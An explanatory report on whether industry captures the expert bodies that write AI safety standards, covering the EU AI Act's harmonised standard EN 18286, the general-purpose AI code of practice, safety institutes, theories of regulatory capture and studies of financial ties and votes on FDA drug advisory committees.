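# Industry influence on the expert bodies that write AI safety standards

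## Who writes AI safety standards, and what force do they have?

AI safety standards are documents that set out how companies should design, test, document and supervise artificial intelligence so that it does not harm people. Lawmakers rarely write them. They tend to set a broad duty, such as managing risk, and leave the detail to bodies of experts, many of whom work for the companies that will have to follow the standards. Researchers have long asked whether rules made this way protect the public or the industry. They have studied the panels that advise on new drugs, the doctors who write treatment guidelines and the engineers who vote on technical standards, all groups that began this work long before the AI bodies existed.

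In AI the work falls to standards committees, to the group that drafted the European Union's code of practice, and to government safety institutes.

The worldwide standards committee for AI is SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Its standards include ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI concepts and terms, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how organisations should manage AI. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up their own committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. It adopts some of SC 42's standards and writes new ones where EU law requires something different. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development.

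The code of practice covers general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Independent experts prepared it in a process open to many interested parties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission, the EU's executive, published the code in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to makers of the most advanced models. The commitments are fairly concrete. Commitment 8, for example, obliges a company to name who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

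AI safety institutes are part of government. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023 and have since renamed them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They mainly evaluate models, which means giving a model tasks to find out, for instance, whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or misuse biology. They also publish research and write guidelines and testing protocols that companies and regulators may adopt.

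### One requirement, from law to presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Article 17 requires every provider of such a system (the company that develops it and places it on the market) to keep a documented quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, data, testing, risk management and monitoring after sale. But BSI, the British national standards body, points out that the Act does not define a detailed standard for those procedures. A company relying on the Act alone would know that it needs a procedure for managing data, but would have to guess how thorough a regulator expected it to be.

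The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to fill the gap. It issued a standardisation request in 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the standards lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management.

The European Commission considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management under the AI Act, but rejected it. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission explained that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in the purpose of the management system and in what they meant by "risk". ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to other people. A company could therefore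 manage its risks impeccably in ISO's sense and still neglect those harms.

JTC 21's Working Group 2, chaired by a representative of small businesses, then wrote a new standard, EN 18286. Seven Commission officials sit in JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and warn of problems, but they have no vote and do not draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials read all the committee's draft standards for the Act and criticized their structure, their scope, how they fitted together, and the level of detail in their technical requirements.

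The draft of EN 18286, dated October 2025, was the first of the requested standards to reach the enquiry, when national standards bodies collect comments. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. Anyone in a member country could comment, including people with no connection to the national body, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national standards bodies then held a formal vote on the revised text. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, and every member must adopt a finished European standard as a national standard without changing the text. BSI therefore offers this one as BS EN 18286, even though the UK has left the EU.

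Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026. The standard was then a private document with no special legal effect. The Commission still had to judge whether it matched the Act. For the AI standards, the Commission has chosen to use its own staff for this review, though it can call on outside consultants. The reviewers use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It says, for instance, that a standard should be consistent with the legislation, that its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and that its tests should be reproducible. EN 18286 passed, and on 14 October 2026 the Commission published a decision citing it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

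Citation makes EN 18286 a harmonised standard with a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. The Commission's FAQ describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. Without the standard, the firm would have to persuade a regulator that its procedures satisfied Article 17. If it has followed the standard, the regulator has to show that they do not. The law firm CMS adds that the presumption attaches to the mandatory ("shall") clauses, which an annex maps to articles of the Act. The Commission's 2025 request ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, but quality management falls under Article 17. CMS and BSI still treat the presumption as available.

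No provider needs it yet, because EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The committees' slowness contributed to the delay. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union) lists the late preparation of standards among the reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than legislators expected. JTC 21's timetable therefore affected when the Act would apply, even though no parliament had given the committee a say over that.

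### How voluntary documents bind

No company has to follow EN 18286. A provider may build its own quality system and argue that it meets Article 17, but it would have to pay to make that case and might lose, while its competitors relied on the standard's presumption of conformity. Most firms will probably follow the standard because it is cheaper, so it will in effect determine what the law requires of them.

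The EU's Court of Justice has gone some way towards treating harmonised standards as law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute over building stone, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, although a private organisation wrote it and nobody is obliged to use it. The Court also expected the Commission to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and to check the final drafts before publishing references to them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which the standards bodies sell. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people should have free access to the law and these standards were part of it.

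There is disagreement about what the rulings mean for standards that are still being written. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21 in 2025. The group argued that if standards are law, the committee should follow the principles that govern lawmaking, and the public should be able to see whom the experts work for and what their minutes contain. The Commission answered that a standard has legal effects only once the Official Journal cites it. On this view, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not law, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

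The Commission's reading has some support, because the 2024 case did concern finished standards. But it means the public gains a right to the text when it is settled, after which only the European Parliament and member states can lodge a formal objection. Outsiders can read and criticise the draft during the enquiry, but they cannot learn from it who asked for which clause. In a notice of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed.

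There is also a gap between the monitoring that the Court expects and the power that the Commission believes it has. The Commission accepts that it must check whether a standard fits the law, but maintains that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that does. It can refuse to cite a bad standard, and Article 41 of the Act allows it to write its own "common specifications" instead, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any. If a strict draft and a lenient draft would both pass the review, the committee chooses between them.

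The code of practice has less force than harmonised standards. Only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity, so the code's signatories cannot claim one. The Commission instead offers them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance another way. xAI left out two chapters, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Lawyers have begun to treat the code much as they treat legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies the ordinary methods of statutory interpretation to Commitment 8, examining its wording, its purpose and how it fits the surrounding law.

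A safety institute's guidelines have even less formal force. They matter when an organization with more power adopts them, for instance when a company builds a test into its release process or a regulator cites a protocol.

### Why governments delegate the work

Europe has made product law this way since 1985, when the New Approach policy confined legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. One attraction is that a committee can revise a standard without reopening the statute. The Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and legislators added its rules for general-purpose models during that time.

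The Commission's main argument, however, is that the committee needs industry's knowledge. Turning a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can test takes people who have built AI systems, and many of them work in industry. Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed that JTC 21 adopt the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no job, payment or other interest that could bias their judgement. The Commission replied that such a rule would shut out the companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it badly needs. The Commission is unusually candid about accepting experts with conflicts of interest in order to get their knowledge.

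Expertise does seem to be scarce. At JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025, which drew around 200 registered participants, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of it. Yet the Commission also assured the Ombudsman that it had enough expertise in-house to review every one of the resulting standards. Both statements can be true, because reviewing a text is easier than writing one. But together they suggest that governments depend on industry less completely than the argument from scarce expertise implies. Britain's safety institute had funding of around £100 million and had hired dozens of researchers by 2024, so a government willing to pay can employ at least some of these experts itself.

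Another reason the Commission gives is that companies are the main users of standards and can reasonably expect a central role in writing them. This reason is weaker for a safety standard than for a standard on plug dimensions, because the people a hiring system rejects never use EN 18286 but have as much at stake in it as the vendor does. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's part in standard-setting, together with the discretion the Act leaves to providers, could dilute the constraints on AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision.

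### Where influence can enter

A company that wanted to steer such a text could, most obviously, put its own people on the committee, which experts join by applying through a national standards body. It could also pay committee members who sit there in another capacity. Standards work takes years and someone has to fund it, and Corporate Europe Observatory has demanded that consultants be required to disclose their clients. The company could also try to influence the vote. Each national standards body takes its position from a mirror committee in its own country, so a company with offices in many countries can argue its case in many of them.

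Writing the first draft may give more influence than any of these. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, worried about delay, asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most overdue standards. If the enquiry on a draft goes well, the boards may also skip the formal vote, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then be held for the next version. A sound objection might therefore not change the version that companies first rely on.

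The last issue is control over information. JTC 21's internal platform lists each expert under the national body that appointed them but doesn't name their employer. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they pass on what they heard outside the official minutes. The safety institutes cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so what they can test depends largely on what the company agrees to show them.

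## What counts as capture, and how could it be shown?

A captured body is, roughly, one that consistently serves the industry it deals with at the public's expense. Industry involvement doesn't by itself prove capture, because a company can seat its staff on a committee, pay other members and write the first draft, and the resulting standard may still be a good one. Scholars disagree about how much a critic has to prove before calling a body captured.

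### Definitions

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account in 1971. He concluded that industries acquire regulation "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). His examples were state weight limits for trucks and licences for occupations. The reasoning is that one rule can make or lose a firm a great deal of money while costing each member of the public very little, so the firm organises to influence the rule while the public does not.

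Stigler also proposed inferring a rule's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this method has done a lot of damage. Every regulation moves money around, so anyone looking for winners will find some. They cite an American limit on cotton dust in factories. Once the large firms complied, they stopped asking for changes, and an economist concluded that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. But the rule might have survived through inertia, or because the public liked it.

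Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research gives a broad and a narrow definition of capture, and Dickinson quotes both. Under the broad definition, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which would include a disability charity winning a clause on accessible software. Under the narrow one, it is regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies meant to control them, which would exclude a private committee such as JTC 21.

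Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test with three parts. Suppose a standard for hiring software loses a requirement for outside testing between its first draft and its last. A critic who alleges capture must first give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, such as that outside tests catch discrimination that vendors miss, at a tolerable cost. The critic must then show that the text moved away from that interest and towards the vendors'. Finally, the critic must give evidence that the vendors intended the change and worked for it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

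Few cases pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think the closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry to the American airline business, but even there they find industry action hard to prove. They admit that their test will miss some real capture, and accept this because they believe false diagnoses are more common. That trade-off is worse when a committee keeps its minutes private, as JTC 21 does, because outsiders cannot get the evidence that the third part of the test requires, so a failure to prove capture is only weak evidence that it did not happen.

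Capture also comes in degrees. Under *weak* capture, industry influence makes a rule less useful, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under *strong* capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced entirely. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common. They also describe *corrosive* capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced, whereas Stigler's followers worried mainly about firms that wanted more regulation to keep rivals out.

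The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring it by the aims of statutes. That works fairly well for the EU's standards, and the Commission made this kind of comparison when it decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the AI Act. But companies lobby over statutes too, so a standard can match a law that industry has already weakened. And a safety institute with no regulatory powers may have no statute detailed enough to measure it against.

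### Lobbying, useful advice and sincere agreement

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision, and it may fail or improve the result. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count it as capture only when it produces a policy that harms the public interest, and they regard some industry participation as desirable. For example, a vendor's engineer who tells a committee that a proposed accuracy test gives a different answer on every run is serving her employer, but she is also right that the test needs fixing.

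Sincere agreement is harder to classify. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators can come to favour an industry without bribes or the hope of a job. They tend to adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Kwak calls this *cultural capture*. In 2010, staff setting up a new American consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company. When an executive there mistook a man who worked for the bank's regulator for a member of the bureau's team, the man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

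Most of Kwak's evidence for the mechanism comes from experiments. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although the army had assigned them at random. Kwak accepts that in most real cases nobody could prove that such loyalties decided a policy, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that it was hard to distinguish cultural capture from "plain old ideology". Carpenter and Moss would count a shared outlook as capture only if firms had deliberately cultivated it for their own benefit and it had harmed the public.

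This matters for AI because many of the experts trained in the same university departments and worked at the same few companies. If they all call a safety test impractical, outsiders cannot tell whether they say so because they tried it and it failed, or because none of them has ever met a person harmed by the untested system.

### What AI policy experts report

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These came up most often:

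| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies publish their own safety policies, which become the starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academia | 10 | University researchers depend on companies for computing power |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
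| Status | 7 | Executives dismiss outside experts as outdated |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored content |

Most interviewees worried about having rules that were too weak, or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Interviewees thought industry's greater resources gave it an advantage in standards bodies, and one suggested that some companies could be deliberately delaying the work. Yet most did not think American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that it was.

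The counts show which channels well-placed people noticed, which is useful because so much of the activity is private, but they don't measure how much effect each channel had. The researchers chose interviewees partly by convenience and contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table they showed interviewees may also have prompted some of the answers. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven, so even this fairly small group had no common benchmark for deciding whether a policy had gone wrong.

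A newer study, AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, covers more cases but has a similar limit. It examined 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 instances that fitted its patterns of capture. News stories are good evidence that companies tried to influence events, but they can rarely show what officials would have decided without the lobbying. Journalists also have little reason to write about lobbying that failed.

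### Is AI unusually prone to capture?

Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety regulation is vulnerable to capture. According to Dickinson, Metcalf's reasons are rapid innovation, the gap between what companies and regulators know, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, says Metcalf worries that powerful incumbents will exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage.

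The knowledge gap seems to deserve the most weight, since a committee that cannot check a company's account of its own system has to trust that account or do without it. But governments can narrow the gap. They can require disclosure, and they can hire researchers, as Britain has. The speed of AI development has a less clear effect. It keeps regulators dependent on industry for current knowledge, but it also makes it hard for a company to know which rule will suit it in three years.

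Concentration helps firms organise only as far as they want the same thing. Developers of general-purpose models would like the duties to fall on the businesses that deploy the models, and those businesses would presumably prefer the reverse. Carpenter and Moss expect firms to unite more easily behind looser rules, which cut costs for all of them, than behind barriers that help some at the expense of others. If so, Metcalf's three conditions point towards corrosive capture at least as much as towards the misuse of strict safety rules. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that regulatory barriers mattered much when training a model already cost billions of dollars. Another thought that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, so that they would spend little more while their competitors had to catch up.

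Groups other than AI companies also have a stake in AI regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the livelihoods of lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, any of which might try to make an AI regulator serve its own interests.

Metcalf's argument is therefore a reason to investigate whether capture is happening in AI, but it can't replace that investigation. Dickinson uses the danger of capture to argue for leaving AI mostly to general law. That doesn't follow if the capture is corrosive, because the companies then wanted fewer rules in the first place.

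### Three explanations for one correlation

Suppose that 20 experts vote on whether to drop outside testing from the hiring standard. Ten have financial ties to vendors, and eight of them vote to drop it, compared with four of the ten without ties. The money may have changed people's views, or companies may have hired people who already thought the tests were useless, or they may have hired the people who knew most about testing. The table uses invented numbers to show what each explanation implies.

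| Explanation | Experts with ties who vote to drop the tests | Experts without ties who do | Experts with ties, if they had never had them | Experts without ties, if they knew what the others know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money changed their views | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Companies hired people who agreed | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Companies hired people who knew more | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

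An observer sees only the votes, which are identical in every row. The last two columns describe things that never happened.

The right policy depends on which explanation is true. If all 20 experts vote, the committee drops the tests by 12 votes to 8. If it excludes everyone with industry ties, it keeps the tests by 6 to 4. Excluding them corrects a bias if the money was responsible for their votes, but it is a mistake if they knew something that the others didn't. If companies hired people who already agreed with them, exclusion removes honest opinions, and we can't determine from the votes alone whether those opinions were correct.

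Hiring people who already agree can still give a company undue influence, though. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people whose sincere convictions happen to match their own. Company funding can let an academic attend years of standards meetings that an equally sincere critic may be unable to afford, which shifts the committee's balance even if nobody changes their mind.

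Researchers can sometimes separate these explanations by checking whether an expert's votes changed after the payments began, or whether the expert favours the paying company's products over its rivals'. Some of these checks are possible in the drug committee studies because the members' votes are public, but none are possible for JTC 21, whose own platform does not list experts' employers.

The same difficulty arises for whole institutions. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observes that generations of studies have found agency decisions correlated with what industry wants, but few could rule out other causes. For instance, industry and the public sometimes want the same thing.

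### Four grades of evidence

The weakest grade of evidence is *composition*, meaning who sits on a body and who pays them. It is usually the easiest to collect, and it shows that an industry had the opportunity to steer a decision. But a committee full of company employees might still write a strict standard, perhaps because their employers already meet it.

*Access* (who met the drafters, who commented and who saw the text early) is a little better as evidence, because it shows what companies did. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023. One of their interviewees said that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year. Those shares are large, but a meeting may not affect what is decided.

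*Changes to text* are the first grade of evidence that can reveal a shift. A researcher can compare successive drafts with what companies asked for, as the published drafts of the EU's code of practice allow. A match is stronger evidence if the new clause copies a company's wording, or if the drafters overruled other participants' objections without giving a reason. It can still mislead, since the company may have been right or may have asked for a change the drafters already intended to make.

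The best evidence compares outcomes with a benchmark that the industry did not set, such as an independent review of the same data or the harm that followed. A good comparison covers many decisions because, as Kwak points out, a sensible policy can have a bad result by chance. For EN 18286, there can be no record of harm under the Act's high-risk duties before December 2027. Until then, the nearest benchmark is the Act itself, but a stricter draft might also have met it.

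## Do financial ties change how drug advisers vote?

To find out whether money changes an expert's vote, a researcher needs to know how each expert voted, who was paying them and which company stood to gain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines can go on sale, makes much of this public for its outside advisers, so its advisory committees are the best-measured case of industry ties on expert bodies.

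At a 2005 meeting that drew particular attention, a committee weighed the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the votes of members with ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, cite the episode as a reason for concern. But one meeting may be a fluke, so they and several later teams looked for the same pattern across many meetings.

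### What the committees do and what their members disclose

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. A typical committee has about ten standing members, mostly academic scientists and doctors, and the FDA adds temporary members when a meeting needs particular expertise. The company seeking approval, called the *sponsor*, presents its evidence, and members of the public may speak. The committee then votes on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

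The vote does not bind the FDA, but it does influence the agency's decisions. Joseph Daval found that from 2010 to 2021 the agency declined to approve 67% of the drugs that received a negative vote, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

Before each meeting, members fill in a form about their financial ties to companies that the outcome could affect. It covers investments, jobs, consulting, grants, patents and recent speaking fees. The interests of a spouse or dependent child also count, and so can a grant to the member's university for research that the member has no part in. The FDA relies on what members report, and officials told GAO that they do not check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

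Federal law bars members from meetings that could affect their own finances unless the FDA grants a waiver. The agency can grant one if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's integrity, or if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict. In January 2025, for instance, it let a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms help review an injection for leg pain. It judged the expertise necessary, and the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside property. The FDA must publish each waiver, with the size of the interest and the agency's reason, at least 15 days before the meeting.

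Most of the evidence on how members with financial ties vote comes from meetings held before 2008, because the FDA now grants few of the waivers that let them take part. Waivers used to be routine. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, found that at least one member had a conflict at 70% to 90% of the drug meetings they studied in the years before 2008. A 2007 law capped the number of waivers, and from 2009 the Obama administration discouraged them further. By 2010 the share of meetings with a conflicted member had fallen to 3%. Congress removed the cap in 2012. Between June 2018 and September 2024, the FDA's 17 drug committees other than those reviewing opioids invited members 2,566 times. Members stayed out because of a possible conflict 123 times, and the FDA granted 51 waivers, 24 of them on the cancer drugs committee.

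The FDA also issues "appearance authorisations", which let members take part when they have no disqualifying financial interest but a reasonable person might question their impartiality. Xu and co-authors (2017) counted 201 of these at 385 meetings between 2008 and 2014, a figure that GAO cites. Federal ethics rules generally stop the FDA from publishing the authorisations, so researchers working from meeting transcripts cannot tell which members had one.

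The meeting transcripts record the conflict-of-interest waivers, which an official reads out at the start, and how each member voted. Members often answer a yes-or-no question about one company's product, so it is fairly clear which answer the sponsor wants. The transcripts don't show how members with the most serious conflicts would have voted, because the FDA had already excluded them.

### The first studies found little

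Lurie and colleagues examined 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting member disclosed a financial tie, and members recused themselves or were kept out in only about 1% of cases. To study votes, the team picked one yes-or-no question about a product from each of the 76 meetings that had a usable one. They then compared the votes of members with and without ties at the same meeting, which controls for differences in drug quality.

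Members with any tie were 1.10 times as likely as untied members to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). If half the untied members backed a drug, about 55% of the tied members would. Oddly, the effect came from ties to the sponsor's *competitors*, where the ratio was 1.20. For ties to the sponsor itself the ratio was 0.74, but the interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so these members could have been either less or more likely to vote for the drug. The team excluded unanimous votes, which cannot show a difference between members, and that left only 11 meetings with a sponsor tie.

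Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. The FDA did not dispute the calculations but objected to the interpretation. It argued that a consultant to a rival firm presumably gains when the drug fails, so members with competitor ties had been voting against their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues had suggested that a tie to any drug company might indicate a generally favourable attitude to industry. Both interpretations fit the data. A rival may also not always want a rejection, since a lenient decision on one drug might help the next one of its type.

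The FDA then paid a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to repeat the analysis with more meetings. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added meetings on vaccines, other biological products and medical devices, and extended the period to early 2008. It covered 172 meetings, but 74 of these came from the first study, so the two sets of results are not independent. The ratio was again below 1 for sponsor ties (0.85) and above 1 for competitor ties (1.13), but neither differed significantly from 1.

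Ackerley and colleagues also simulated the votes of members with financial ties, setting each member's chance of voting yes to the share of untied members at the same meeting who had voted yes. If ties made no difference, members with ties to competitors would have cast about 82 votes for the products. They cast 95, more than chance would readily explain. Members with ties to sponsors cast 29, against an expected 34, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of members voting for their own financial interests.

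Both studies also examined how votes would have turned out without the members who had financial ties. In the first study, no outcome would have changed. In the second, 7 of 139 would have, mostly to or from an even split. Only one would have reversed, a 9 to 6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of the FluMist vaccine exceeded its risks for certain young children. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they assume that everyone else would have voted the same way. A persuasive member with financial ties can sway colleagues who have none, and before the FDA switched from sequential to simultaneous voting, members could also hear earlier votes before casting their own.

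The bigger weakness is that both studies grouped different kinds of ties together. They treated a modest lecture fee the same as a seat on a company's board of advisers. They also put a member who worked for both the sponsor and its competitors into both groups, although such a member has no clear interest in either result.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

Pham-Kanter (2014) separated these people. Her data covered drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011, in which 1,379 members cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions. She used a statistical model to compare members with different kinds of tie to members with none, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so an odds ratio of 2 means that a tied member's odds are twice an untied member's. The last column of the table converts her results into percentages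 for a drug on which an untied member is equally likely to vote yes or no.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor only, as a member of its advisory board | 4.97 | 83% |

The advisory boards here are the companies' own panels of paid outside experts. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2016), a summary by the study's publisher, Milbank Memorial Fund, reports that committee members who owned part of the sponsor or were paid to speak for it were also more likely to vote in its favour, if they had no such ties to a competitor. Members who took speaking or similar fees (honoraria) from both the sponsor and a competitor were, if anything, less likely to back the sponsor than members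 with no ties. Those with ties only to competitors showed no detectable bias.

Several things could explain the contrast. An expert who advises five companies in the same field helps one client and may hurt four others by voting for a drug, so the incentives partly cancel. Such an expert also has less to lose by annoying any one client. And companies may choose the two kinds of adviser differently. Several firms will want to hire the leading authority on a disease, while a doctor who advises only one firm may do so because she believes in its drug. She may even have helped plan the drug's trials, in which case the FDA is asking her to judge work that is partly her own.

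Of the three explanations for a link between ties and votes, superior knowledge fits the contrast least well. If knowledge produced the extra yes votes, experts with several clients should cast them too, since they are unlikely to know less. A general sympathy for drug companies should also show up in that group. The likelier explanations are the money itself and a prior belief in the particular drug, and we cannot tell those two apart from the votes. A conflict of interest rule might reasonably treat them alike, because either way the member arrives already leaning towards the sponsor.

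However, the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could be due to chance, since the published p-values imply that it is roughly one standard error. Members with several ties may therefore also lean slightly towards the sponsor. The advisory board result is much larger but also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15 implied by its p-value. Golec and Cooper add that Pham-Kanter counted every question put to a vote, including technical ones about how to measure a drug's effect. A meeting with 17 questions therefore counted far more than a meeting with one, and a few long meetings could account for the main result.

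Still, this is the only one of these studies that tested the distinction directly, and its finding fits the weak earlier results. If exclusive ties matter and mixed ones mostly don't, a study that pools them will find little effect. According to AJMC, Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, told a later conference that a tie alone is "not something to get criminally outraged about" and that whether there is a problem depends on the type of tie.

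### Why a broader measure reverses the result

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, looked only at votes on whether to recommend approval. They found a consistent but weak positive relation between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow measure of conflict. Under a broader measure, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval, and the relation was statistically significant.

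This is probably because the two measures pick out different people. The FDA's measure focuses on interests that a particular meeting could affect, while a broader measure also counts looser links to the industry. The researchers who have the most of these looser links tend to be the ones companies most want to work with, so the broader measure may reflect eminence as much as money. If eminent researchers are harder to convince, they will vote "no" more often, and the negative relation would not mean that industry money makes anyone stricter.

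Cooper and Golec's other results fit this account. They found stronger evidence that characteristics such as expertise drove members' votes than that financial ties did. An earlier version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also named links to advocacy groups as an influence. A small study for the FDA had found that members with greater expertise were more likely to need waivers, so comparing members with and without ties partly means comparing more and less expert members.

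Cooper and Golec also studied the 2007 law that capped waivers. They report that it effectively excluded members with conflicts, that average expertise then fell sharply, and that members voted for approval *more* often, the opposite of what the law's supporters wanted. Any strict exclusion rule might reduce expertise in this way. The rise in yes votes is harder to attribute to the law, because the FDA changed its voting procedure at around the same time and also became more selective about which drugs it sent to committees, which could itself have changed the votes. The FDA sent about half of new drugs to a committee in 2010 and 6% in 2021, according to Daval's figures.

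Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) analysed 5,719 votes at 316 meetings and found that experts with conflicts of interest voted for approval 64.2% of the time and those without 62.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The institute paid for the study, and its board of overseers then included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. Public Citizen and the FDA, which produced two of the other main data sets, also had an interest in the answer. The three organisations nonetheless found rather similar numbers and disagreed mostly about how to interpret them.

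### Did the tied members vote well?

Favoring the sponsor is harmful only if it leads to worse decisions, and few researchers have tried to measure whether it does. Golec and Cooper used the FDA's final decision as a benchmark. When the agency approved a drug, members with conflicts of interest were about 40% less likely than others to have voted against it. Golec and Cooper took this as a sign that excluding members with conflicts could lower the quality of advice.

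The comparison is weaker than it looks. The FDA sees the committee's advice before deciding, so its decision is not an independent check. Any group that votes yes more readily will also agree more often with approvals, whether or not they are sound.

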